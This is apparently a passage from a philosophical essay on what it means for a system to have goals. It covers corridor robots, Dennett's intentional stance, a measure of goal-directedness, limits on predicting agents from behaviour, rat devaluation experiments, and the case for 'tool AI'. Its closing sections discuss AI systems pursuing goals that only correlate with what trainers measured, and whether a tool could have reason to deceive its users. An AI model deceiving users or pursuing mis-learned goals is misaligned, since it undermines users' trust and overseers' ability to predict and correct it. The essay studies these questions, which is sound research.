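Other philosophers exclude the pendulum by requiring a negative feedback mechanism, which it lacks. The book *Teleology* (2024), also by Tugby, sets out a more permissive reply: accept that the pendulum and the ball are very slightly goal-directed. The ball can overcome only a tiny range of disturbances, since it does not return if someone lifts it out of its bowl. This reply seems reasonable if goal-directedness comes in degrees anyway, and accepting it causes few problems, since a homing missile is still far more goal-directed than a ball.

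Okasha's deeper worry is that the supposed examples of goal-directedness may have nothing in common except that people tend to see purpose in them. They include embryos, kidneys, migrating birds and steam engines, which work in very different ways. A biologist who learns how a salamander regrows a leg learns nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream. The biologist David McFarland took this doubt furthest, questioning whether the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal at all, in a debate that Montefiore and Noble (1989) published in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*. Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes do share something real, it is most likely an internal representation of the goal, which need not be conscious.

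Okasha may be right that implicit goal-directedness is not a single natural kind with a single mechanism, but the concept can still be useful. Someone who knows that Robot B converges on cell 4 can predict where it will go after a shove, whatever mechanism takes it there.

### Goals that a system never reaches

A missile that chases a decoy flare still seems to have had the goal of hitting the aircraft. This is a problem for the view that a goal is a pattern of success, because a system that always fails would then have no goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits other goals.

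The obvious repair is to define goals by what a system *would* do. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would chase and catch it. Tugby shows that this repair runs into the same difficulties as philosophers' later attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in a test. Critics have found three kinds of counterexample to those attempts, and each has a counterpart for goals:

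| Counterexample | Ordinary disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Fink*: the test itself removes the tendency | A wire is live, but a machine cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it | The cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse |
| *Antidote*: the tendency remains, but something blocks its effect | A uranium pile would undergo a runaway chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation | A bird of prey hunts to kill, but unusual shadows keep spoiling its aim |
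| *Mimicker*: the effect occurs without the tendency | A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates the noise it makes would tear it up if anyone struck it | A bird that always wounds its prey without killing it behaves as if wounding were its goal |

David Lewis proposed dealing with finks by requiring that whatever underlies the disposition inside the object stay in place during the test. This does not help with antidotes, because the boron rods leave the uranium unchanged. A philosopher could add "provided there are no obstacles", but a full list of possible obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is instead defined as anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes trivial: the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

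On David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's more promising proposal, an object has a disposition if it would produce the effect in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This resembles the dispositional account's requirement of varied circumstances. A single piece of salmon no longer matters much, because it spoils only one case out of many. The proposal leaves open what proportion is suitable and which cases are relevant. It also doesn't settle why the cat is crouching. The cat would go after a bowl of cream in most cases where one appeared, but it is not at the mousehole for cream. A defender of the dispositional account can say that the cat tends to pursue both mice and cream, but would probably have to look inside the cat to learn which tendency is producing the crouch.

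Tugby goes further and concludes that goal-directedness may be a *power*, meaning a real property of a system that is by its nature directed towards an outcome, whether or not the outcome ever occurs. On this view, the power explains what the cat would do, and statements about what it would do are only evidence of the power. The philosopher Alexander Bird (2025), reviewing *Teleology*, replies that ordinary properties and the laws of nature can together explain everything in the actual world that powers can. For machines, Bird's reply is convincing. When Robot B pushes against a locked gate, its table and motor are enough to explain why it would walk on to cell 4 if someone opened the gate.

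Either way, a system can have a strong tendency that never shows because something in its surroundings always blocks it. An observer who has only seen the system in those surroundings has little evidence about what it would do elsewhere.

Bird also gives an example that counts against any purely dispositional account. The numbers on one thermostat's dial have slipped, so when the user sets it to 20, it heats the room to 18 degrees. A second thermostat has its numbers in the right place, and the user sets it to 18. The two devices now have exactly the same dispositions, but Bird says the first is failing to reach its goal of 20 degrees, while the second is reaching its goal of 18.

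One possible answer is that both devices have the goal of 18 degrees, and that the goal of 20 belongs to the person who turned the dial. Bird's remarks lend this some support. Bird thinks that a thermostat's dial plausibly represents a temperature only because of the intentions of its designers and users, and that an identical object that came together by accident would not be a thermostat unless somebody used it as one. If we accept this answer, we can no longer say that the first thermostat is making a mistake, only that it does not do what its user wants.

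### Goals that cannot exist

A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up. This is hard to explain with a theory based on feedback from the goal, because no signal can reach the salmon from a stream that is not there. A theory based on what the salmon would do in other conditions can explain it, since the salmon would have reached the stream if it had still been flowing.

Douglas Ehring, another critic of Nagel, gave a harder case, in which Smith is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Physics rules this out, so Smith would not succeed in any physically possible circumstances, and Smith's behaviour does not converge on success from any starting point. Trestman accepted that a system probably cannot have a physically impossible goal unless it represents that goal explicitly.

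In *Teleology*, Tugby tries to extend the theory of powers to such cases. Tugby holds that types of outcome exist as abstract objects, even if no example could ever occur, so Smith's behaviour can be directed at the type "travelling faster than light". This is a large metaphysical commitment to make just to explain the spaceship case, and Tugby doubts that it would cover logical impossibilities, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture.

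Suppose Robot A's engineer gives it an impossible goal by typing "goal = 3.5". The robot steps right from cells 1, 2 and 3 and left from cells 4 and 5, so it ends up moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4. Robot B does the same if its engineer changes only the entry for cell 4 from "stay" to "left". On the representational account, Robot A has a goal it can never reach, and Robot B has none. On the dispositional account, both robots tend to stay within half a cell of 3.5, and that is all their goals consist in. This account leaves out what Robot A's engineer asked for, but it correctly describes what both robots will do.

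### The queen that comes out early

Real programs are more complicated than corridor robots, and people often credit them with aims that nobody gave them. Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett added that nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

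Dennett recommends describing systems in this way whenever it helps to predict them, an approach called the intentional stance. Cummins asks what in the machine would make the description true. One possibility is that the program has a rule for deploying its highest-rated piece, so that in most games the running machine constructs the goal "deploy the queen". This goal would not appear in the program's text, but the machine would still represent it, just as STRIPS represents the subgoals it constructs. Cummins therefore supposes that the machine never constructs such a goal, and describes three ways the system could still contain the information.

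A program's position in its flow of control can carry information, because the program reaches some instructions only after certain things have happened. Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, although no entry in its memory records this.

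Suppose a chess program considers its pieces from least to most valuable, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it has found no move that scores at least 10. Its designer, thinking mainly of the later stages of the game, gave most of the points for aggression. This program can bring its queen out early, even though the order looks like a way of keeping the queen at home. In the opening, the best pawn, knight, bishop and rook moves might score 3, 6, 7 and 0, so the program turns to the queen, finds a move that scores 11 and plays it. Later, when there is more to attack, a knight move might score 12, and the program would play it without considering the queen.

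Part of the information that specifies a goal can be in the environment. For example, directions to a house may consist only of turns and landmarks, such as two lefts, then a right, then opposite the blue car. Nobody can work out the address from the directions and the starting point alone. They have to follow the directions on the ground or on a detailed map, because the location also depends on the layout of the streets.

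Similarly, a chess program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them, and the program ends up in positions where it can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. Neither the programmer nor the program has any policy about queens. Cummins remarks that if bringing the queen out early is anyone's goal, it is the opponent's. The weakness is still the program's, just as bad directions are at fault when they lead a visitor to the bus depot.

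A chess program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that such a program thinks it should bring its queen out, although this seems to be the best case for saying so. The machine executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. Executing the rule gives the machine only a disposition to bring its queen out early.

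### Why executing a rule is not believing it

Cummins's argument depends on the role beliefs play. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning, and evidence can count for or against it. The chess program's representation of the board has roughly this role, since the program uses it to work out moves and updates it as the game goes on. The instruction about the queen lacks this role, because the program cannot combine it with other information or detect that it keeps losing games because of it.

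The same contrast appears between novices and experts who repair appliances. A novice believes that an appliance will not start if it is unplugged, and has to infer from this that the plug needs checking. An expert simply checks the plug when the appliance will not start. According to Cummins, the expert has an instruction about what to do, while the novice has a fact from which to work it out, so they do not have the same knowledge in two forms. This explains why the novice is slower and makes different kinds of mistake.

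Cummins argues that the chess program's rules stored on a computer's disk are representations for the interpreter, the separate software that reads the rules and carries them out. If an engineer built the same program directly into circuits, nothing would represent its rules, although it would play the same moves.

This makes Robot B's table ambiguous. The entries are rules that the robot represents if it has a general routine that looks up its moves in a stored table, but if the engineer wired the five responses into its circuits, the robot executes them without representing them. In both versions, the robot has no state that represents cell 4 as the place to reach, so the verdict is the same on the representational account.

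The 4 stored in Robot A's memory affects its movement only because the robot executes a rule that compares its position with that number. The engineer could store this rule in memory too, but something else would then have to execute it. Cummins points out that, in general, what a system knows affects its behaviour only because of the instructions it executes. Every system that acts on a goal representation therefore has at least one disposition that it does not represent, whereas Robot B pursues its goal without a goal representation.

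### Goal or habit?

Cummins's conclusion is about belief. On the dispositional account, a goal doesn't have to be available as a premise in reasoning, so a program could still have the goal of bringing its queen out early even if it doesn't believe that it should.

An experimenter could test this by hemming the queen in with the program's own pawns. We would expect a program with the goal to move a pawn out of the way and, if the opponent guarded one route, to try another. The program that considers its least valuable pieces first would do neither. It turns to the queen only when the other moves score too low, and nothing in its procedure works to free a trapped queen. The program with the explicit instruction does no better if "deploy the queen" means making a queen move when one is legal. In the case of the poor tactics, the opponent is the one who compensates for disturbances, by finding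 another way to threaten the knights when the first one fails.

Whether behaviour is goal-directed also depends on how it ends. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama recently proposed a dynamical theory in which goals are temporary attractors, meaning states towards which a system's activity converges for a while. They require goal-directed behaviour to begin in relation to the goal, adapt on the way, and end appropriately, for instance because the system registers success or gives up for a reason connected with the goal. The instruction about the queen fails the last requirement, because it lapses when the opening is over, whether or not the queen has come out.

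In all three versions, the queen tendency looks more like a habit (a fixed response) than a goal (a fixed outcome that a system reaches by varying its responses).

Psychologists use stricter tests for habit in animals, such as moving a rat's water. Okasha reports Anthony Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action: the action must depend on whether the animal still wants the outcome, and the animal must be sensitive to the causal link between the two. A rat fails the first if it keeps pressing a lever for food that experimenters have made unattractive. Okasha considers the second too demanding, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which reward.

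Robot B would fail on both counts, because its table stays the same whatever happens in cell 4. By Dickinson's criteria it has only a habit, but on the dispositional account it has a goal. Both can be true because Dickinson's test for habit is whether behaviour would change if the outcome lost its value, while the test of plasticity and persistence is whether behaviour changes to secure the outcome.

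A different chess program could have a queen tendency that passes the test of plasticity and persistence. Suppose the program looks several moves ahead and prefers positions in which its pieces can move to the most squares in total. The queen is the most mobile piece, so it usually adds the most to this total once it is in the open. The program would therefore move pawns to let the queen out and look for another route if an opponent blocked one. While searching, it would represent particular positions in which the queen was out, but it would choose them for their totals. Its memory would contain the queen's current square and a rule for counting moves, but nothing that represented the general goal of getting the queen out early.

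## What can behaviour alone tell us about a system's goals?

An opponent who expects a chess program to bring its queen out early can exploit that without seeing its code. Dennett's theory of belief and desire, which is built on predictions of this kind, is the best-known attempt to say what goals are without looking inside the system that has them.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three stances a player can take to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, the player predicts its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would take far too much calculation for a chess move, but it is how anyone knows that an unplugged computer won't make a move. From the *design stance*, the player reads the program and assumes that every part will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*,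 the player works out which move would be most rational, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like a human opponent.

Dennett used the term *intentional system* for anything whose behaviour someone can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, a strategy he called the intentional stance. The definition doesn't require the system to really have beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that doubts about whether a chess computer really has them were misplaced, because a player who speaks of its "information store" and "goal specifications" instead will make exactly the same predictions.

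Both corridor robots are intentional systems. An observer who supposes that Robot B wants to be in cell 4, and knows which cell it is in, will predict all five of its moves without seeing its table. The prediction fails in the ring-shaped corridor, where Robot B does not take the shorter route from cell 1. An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed for its goal, and Robot B is not well designed for a ring.

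The observer can easily explain the failure by supposing the robot doesn't know about the ring. According to Dennett, we do the same with people. When someone acts unexpectedly, we first suppose they didn't hear or had other priorities, and question their rationality only later. This freedom to revise makes the stance useful, but also makes it hard to show that anyone has ascribed the wrong goal.

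### Are the beliefs and desires really there?

We can predict what people will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and Fodor thought the success of these predictions needed an explanation. He thought the likely reason was that people's heads contain internal states with those contents, which cause what they do. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

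Fodor accepted that we often ascribe beliefs to people who haven't stored them, but he held that an ascribed belief explains behaviour only if an internal state with that content helps to cause it. He compared this with the word "water", which people apply to all sorts of impure liquids, although the H<sub>2</sub>O in them explains why they quench thirst. The planets move as Kepler's laws describe, but they don't know the laws, because no internal representation of the laws causes their motion.

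For years, Fodor could add that nobody had a serious alternative explanation. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1988 that neural networks had changed this by reproducing some kinds of behaviour that researchers could previously simulate only with sentence-like representations and rules for manipulating them.

But Stich thought this was no help to Dennett, who wanted to say that beliefs and desires are real in a milder sense than Fodor's. If theories with sentence-like representations turn out best, Fodor is right. If network theories turn out best, but scientists can match beliefs and desires to states of the network, much as they reduce parts of chemistry to physics, beliefs and desires are still as real as Fodor said. If network theories turn out best and no such match is possible, Stich concluded, there are no beliefs and desires at all, so none of the three outcomes leaves room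 for a milder realism.

Dennett had resisted the last conclusion because law courts and everyday life cannot do without talk of beliefs, and because such talk lets us predict behaviour well. Stich replied that lawyers also talk about "acts of God", which an atheist can do without accepting that God exists, and that many discredited theories gave good predictions in their day.

Dennett's fullest answer is his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", which proposes that a pattern is real if the data can be described in some way that is shorter than listing every item. One example is a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, one for each. If only nine dots are wrong, the picture can be given as a short description of the bars plus about 90 bits to locate the wrong dots, at about 10 bits each. If half the dots are wrong, the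 picture is pure noise and has no shorter description. Between these extremes there is a real pattern with some errors in it.

"She wants lunch" summarises a great many movements in a few words, and such a description is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. There may be no matter at an object's centre of gravity (a ring's is in the hole), but a physicist can use it to predict whether the object will topple.

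This partly answers Stich's argument. A pattern in behaviour can be real even if no inner state matches it, so the third outcome doesn't mean there was nothing there. But Stich was right that successful prediction doesn't show that every part of a theory is true. Astronomers who believed in crystal spheres found real patterns in the movements of the planets, but the spheres didn't exist. If people use "desire" partly to mean an inner cause, they could be wrong about the cause even though the pattern is real. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "desire" means.

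Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, also asked why an inner difference should matter if it makes no difference to behaviour. He was then working with engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a humanoid robot, and wrote that they would not care if Cog lacked some inner property unless the lack would make it blunder or fail to learn. The corridor robots suggest one reply. Robot A is easier to redirect than Robot B, a practical difference that nobody can detect by predicting where the robots go.

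Chandler proposes that an organism tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose biological function is to bring that outcome about, and no inner state whose function is to activate the trait for that purpose. The aim is to credit systems with desires they don't represent, without making those desires depend on what an observer finds convenient. Some fungi, for example, trap roundworms in a tightening loop, and Chandler would say that they want to kill the worms. This criterion is more objective than an observer's convenience, but a trait's function depends on its history, so an observer would need to know more than what the fungus does.

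### Every policy is optimal for something

Decision theorists usually express a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible result. A system that pursues the goal acts to make its expected utility as high as it can. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so an observer can't show that a system has a goal just by finding a utility function that its behaviour maximises.

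Take any policy π that chooses one action in each situation. Define a utility function *U* by

*U*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

No step is worth more than 1, so no policy can earn more than *n* over *n* steps. The policy π earns 1 at every step, for a total of *n*, so it is optimal for *U* whatever it does. If a policy chooses at random between several actions, *U* can assign 1 to each action it might take, and the argument still works.

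By this standard, a stone and a robot that drives into a wall all day are both perfect maximisers. But we can write down *U* only if we already know the policy. For Robot B, *U* would be a copy of the table with a 1 beside each listed move, which is no shorter than the behaviour it describes. By contrast, a utility function that assigns 1 to each step spent in cell 4 yields all five moves from a single number.

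MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention two ways of blocking the trivial result. One is to penalise complicated utility functions. The other, which they use, is to let the utility function depend only on selected variables, such as a robot's location, and not on the system's own actions. They then count a system as pursuing a goal only to the extent that the goal predicts its choices better than chance.

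### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves left or right. An observer wants to know to what extent the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

The observer first needs to know what cheese-seeking behaviour would look like. A perfect cheese-seeker would go to the cheese every time, but a clumsy one is possible too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a policy could achieve, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids building in any assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. In the mouse's case, these policies go towards the cheese with some fixed probability *p*. The observer picks the *p* that best predicts what the mouse does and compares it with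 guessing. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | Pa<sub>*D*</sub>) − log (1 / |dom(*D*)|) ) ]

Here *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The policy π′ ranges over the most-random policies for *U*, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the system's actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

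Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on. The best value of *p* is then 0.9. The logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105 and the logarithm of 0.1 is −2.303, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
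|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

In the last row, a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten gets the same score as one that seeks it just as often, because the cheese predicts both mice's movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

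The prediction has to hold across situations, so a mouse that goes left 90 per cent of the time, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for cheese. It reaches the cheese half the time, and no value of *p* predicts its choices better than 0.5 does. It scores 0.37 for being on the left, which seems right. A robot that starts in a random cell of the ring and always steps right scores 0 for every utility function that depends only on cells. Its moves are perfectly predictable, but it leaves each cell as often as it enters it, so it favours none.

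MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where a program has to reach one corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the program choose more of its moves at random. It also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the target region. Success is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed when many policies would do well at the task.

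They then repeated the test without specifying the goal, and the algorithm searched for the utility function over squares that fitted best. This time the score stayed high as the target region grew. The program always headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route very well. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may therefore be narrower than the one its designer rewarded.

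### Which cheese?

The score depends heavily on the variables an observer chooses. If the observer lets the utility function depend on the system's own actions, the triviality proof applies again and every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that it would be uninformative to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes. If the observer instead overlooks the variable the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low. They say that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none.

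The measure also can't reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if a mouse can satisfy its hunger only by reaching the cheese, it will score at least as high for the goal of reaching the cheese as for the goal of being full.

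Rajcic and Søgaard take this worry much further. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or just claim it for later. It might be looking only for something yellow. Adding a condition makes each description of the goal more specific, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit all of them. An experimenter can settle some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse a yellow candle, but some conditions will always remain untested.

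Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is less convincing. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, and argue that the measure then counts any behaviour as directed towards getting it. But every policy scores 0 in that grid, the same as a mouse that moves at random. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available there. That is true, but a score of 0 means that the supposed goal does not help predict the mouse's behaviour, so it gives an observer no reason to ascribe that goal. The measure would, however, miss the goal of a mouse that wanted cheese in a world without any.

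They also add a second mouse. If the mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable. An observer could simplify it by treating the second mouse's actual behaviour as part of the first one's surroundings, but the result might be useless as soon as the second mouse changed its strategy.

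Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a system fits the model somebody has chosen for it. They are right that the score depends on the choice of variables and possible goals, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen the road, the speed is a fact about the car. Similarly, once an observer has chosen the variables, whether the mouse's movements track the cheese is a fact about the mouse. Their argument does count against calling any one of these scores *the* degree to which a system has goals.

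### The same record, two different predictions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows exactly what a system is trying to maximise, and has an unlimited record of its behaviour, may still be unable to predict its choices in new conditions.

Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model of causes and effects. The model need not be a separate part of the AI, as long as the AI behaves as if it had one. They also assume *grounding*, which means that the model is right about the effects of every available decision in the environment where the observer watches the AI.

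In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its aim is for as many patients as possible to recover. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60 per cent with treatment 1, so the AI chooses treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree about everything in the training data:

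| Situation | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The disagreement is possible because only 40 per cent of the training patients had that level of blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The training data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug gave them the same blood pressure. With all patients at that level, treatment 1 could work for 40 to 100 per cent of them, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will think is better.

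More relevant data would help an observer predict the AI's choice. Suppose 90 per cent of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 90 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0. In this example, the observer can be certain of this whenever more than two-thirds of the training patients have that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues proved a general condition of this kind, and showed that watching an AI in several environments tightens the limits.

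The most negative result concerns a change that nobody has fully described. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different in the new hospital, but not what, then no amount of data from the old hospital lets an observer rule out either treatment. Some information about the new patients helps in principle, but in the example it wasn't enough to know that they were older and that 90 per cent had the relevant blood pressure.

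Behaviour can also fail to show how an AI views its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair, from the AI's point of view, if the AI expects that the outcome would have been just as good for the same person had they belonged to a different group. They proved that no record of behaviour can rule out that the AI regards its decisions as fair, or establish that it regards them as even close to fair.

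The discussion so far assumes that the AI's goal is known, but an AI may have learned to pursue something that only correlates with what its trainers measured. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can infer nothing about an AI's choices in new conditions unless they assume something about how closely its goal is related to what the trainers measured.

These are limits on what an observer can *prove*, meaning what holds in every model that fits the data, however contrived. Scientists rarely demand that much. An observer who knows something about how the treatments work, or who gives more weight to simpler models, can often make a reasonable prediction even where Bellot and colleagues' theorems show that certainty is impossible. The theorems do show that more observations of the same kind may add nothing, and that a few in well-chosen new conditions may add a great deal.

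### A rat goes off its food

Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that natural selection makes animals behave sensibly in their normal surroundings, whether or not they have beliefs and desires. To find out whether they do, an experimenter has to put them in situations where their actions no longer have their usual results.

Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that pecks at a visual signal because food has always followed it. The pigeon appears to be pecking to get the food. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. After many trials without food, the pigeon stops pecking, so the food returns. Once food follows the signal again, the pigeon goes back to pecking it. One bird completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting the food restarted the behaviour that prevented it, which is hard to explain if the bird was pecking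 in order to be fed.

The best-known test of this kind is *outcome devaluation*, in which an experimenter makes a reward unattractive and then checks whether the animal still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then taught each rat to avoid one of the foods. The usual method is to let the rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

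| Group | Food earned by pressing | Food the rats learned to avoid | Pressing in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | first food | first food | less |
| Control | first food | second food | more |

The control group matters because illness might make any rat less active. Later tests confirmed that both groups' food aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing must depend on *which* food each group had learned to avoid.

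It also matters that no food arrived in the final test. If the lever had still produced food, the rats could have learned directly that pressing led to something they disliked. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. The rats in the experimental group had learned that pressing produced this food and, separately, that the food was now bad. To press less, they had to combine these two facts, which requires some internal state that stands for the food and influences whether they press.

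This behaviour doesn't prove that the rat has an internal representation of the food, since a large enough table of responses could reproduce anything a system does. It could include the entry "don't press after becoming ill from this food", for example. But the table would need such an entry for every combination of food and action before the rat had encountered it, so an internal representation of the food is a far simpler explanation.

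### When the rat keeps pressing

Rats with more training often keep pressing a lever for a food that they would refuse if offered it. Bouton (2021) explains the standard interpretation in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. In a goal-directed action, the animal connects its response with the outcome and responds because it values that outcome. In a habit, it connects the response directly with the situation, so the sight of the lever or the box is enough to trigger the response, whatever the value of the food.

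In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed levers as much as the control group while the levers produced nothing. Once the levers produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. They had to encounter the pellets again before they changed their behaviour, whereas goal-directed rats change theirs beforehand.

Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of practice. When rats can press freely for long periods, a habit can develop after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton and colleagues trained other rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and these rats still responded to devaluation after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. Only about half of the tones had brought a reward. When every tone brought a reward, the rats formed a habit. Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing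 once the reward is fully predictable. Dickinson had proposed a related idea, that habits form when an animal no longer experiences any link between how much it responds and how much reward it gets.

The distinction also corresponds to a difference in the brain. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports an experiment that damaged the prelimbic cortex, a small region at the front of rats' brains. After limited training, healthy rats respond to a change in the value of their reward, but the rats with this damage did not. So a behavioural test can distinguish two rats that press the same lever for the same food, and the result matches a difference in what their brains can do.

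However, a rat that keeps pressing may still have a goal. Heyes and Dickinson warn that the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, a rat that has learned to press for sugar solution while hungry will press at a different rate when thirsty only if it has already tasted the solution while thirsty. Without that experience, the rat hasn't learned what the solution is worth to it when thirsty, so its unchanged pressing looks like a habit.

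Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found something similar with illness. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order to get sugar solution. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. After a single session with the sugar, some rats immediately had an injection that made them ill. Others had it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, the first action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar again after being ill. An experimenter who had measured only the first action, in rats that had not tasted the sugar again, would have wrongly concluded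 that it was a habit.

The second action is ambiguous in a different way. Balleine and colleagues think that cues the animal associates with the reward partly control the actions close to it. A rat may therefore perform such an action less often because the cues have lost their influence, rather than because it has worked out where the action leads.

Experiments on people have been harder to interpret. An early laboratory study found that extended training made people's responses more habitual, but *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that several later attempts to repeat the result failed. It suggests that many of the apparent habits arose because the experimenters had not made the reward unattractive enough. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still want a few more, and will then keep pressing a button to get them rather than out of habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to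 detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments that used a different test. Researchers trained people for three days to press a key that made a reward more likely, then changed the rule so that pressing made it less likely. In all three experiments, these people reduced their pressing as much as people with less training did.

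## Which account does the case for tool AI rely on?

Supporters of tool AI argue that a system without goals has no reason to work against its users. They and their critics don't all mean the same thing by "goal", so different arguments may rely on different accounts.

### Google Maps has a destination

The best-known version of the case for tool AI comes from Karnofsky, who in 2012 criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worked on how to give it safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of that critique, describes how Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thinks the program has no reason to trick anyone.

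He had already sketched a tool in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, in a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Put more simply, it goes like this:

```
build a utility function U from the user's request
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome of the action from the data
    if U rates the outcome above the best so far, remember the action
report the remembered action
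```

An agent could run the same program as a tool, but with "carry out the remembered action" as the last line. Karnofsky argues that programmers can choose the "report" ending whenever the calculation is a separate step, as it is in nearly all existing software. For example, the quiz program Watson spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

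His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI has a reason to deceive its users only if it has a goal that deceiving them would serve.
2. A tool has no goals.
3. Therefore, a tool has no reason to deceive its users.

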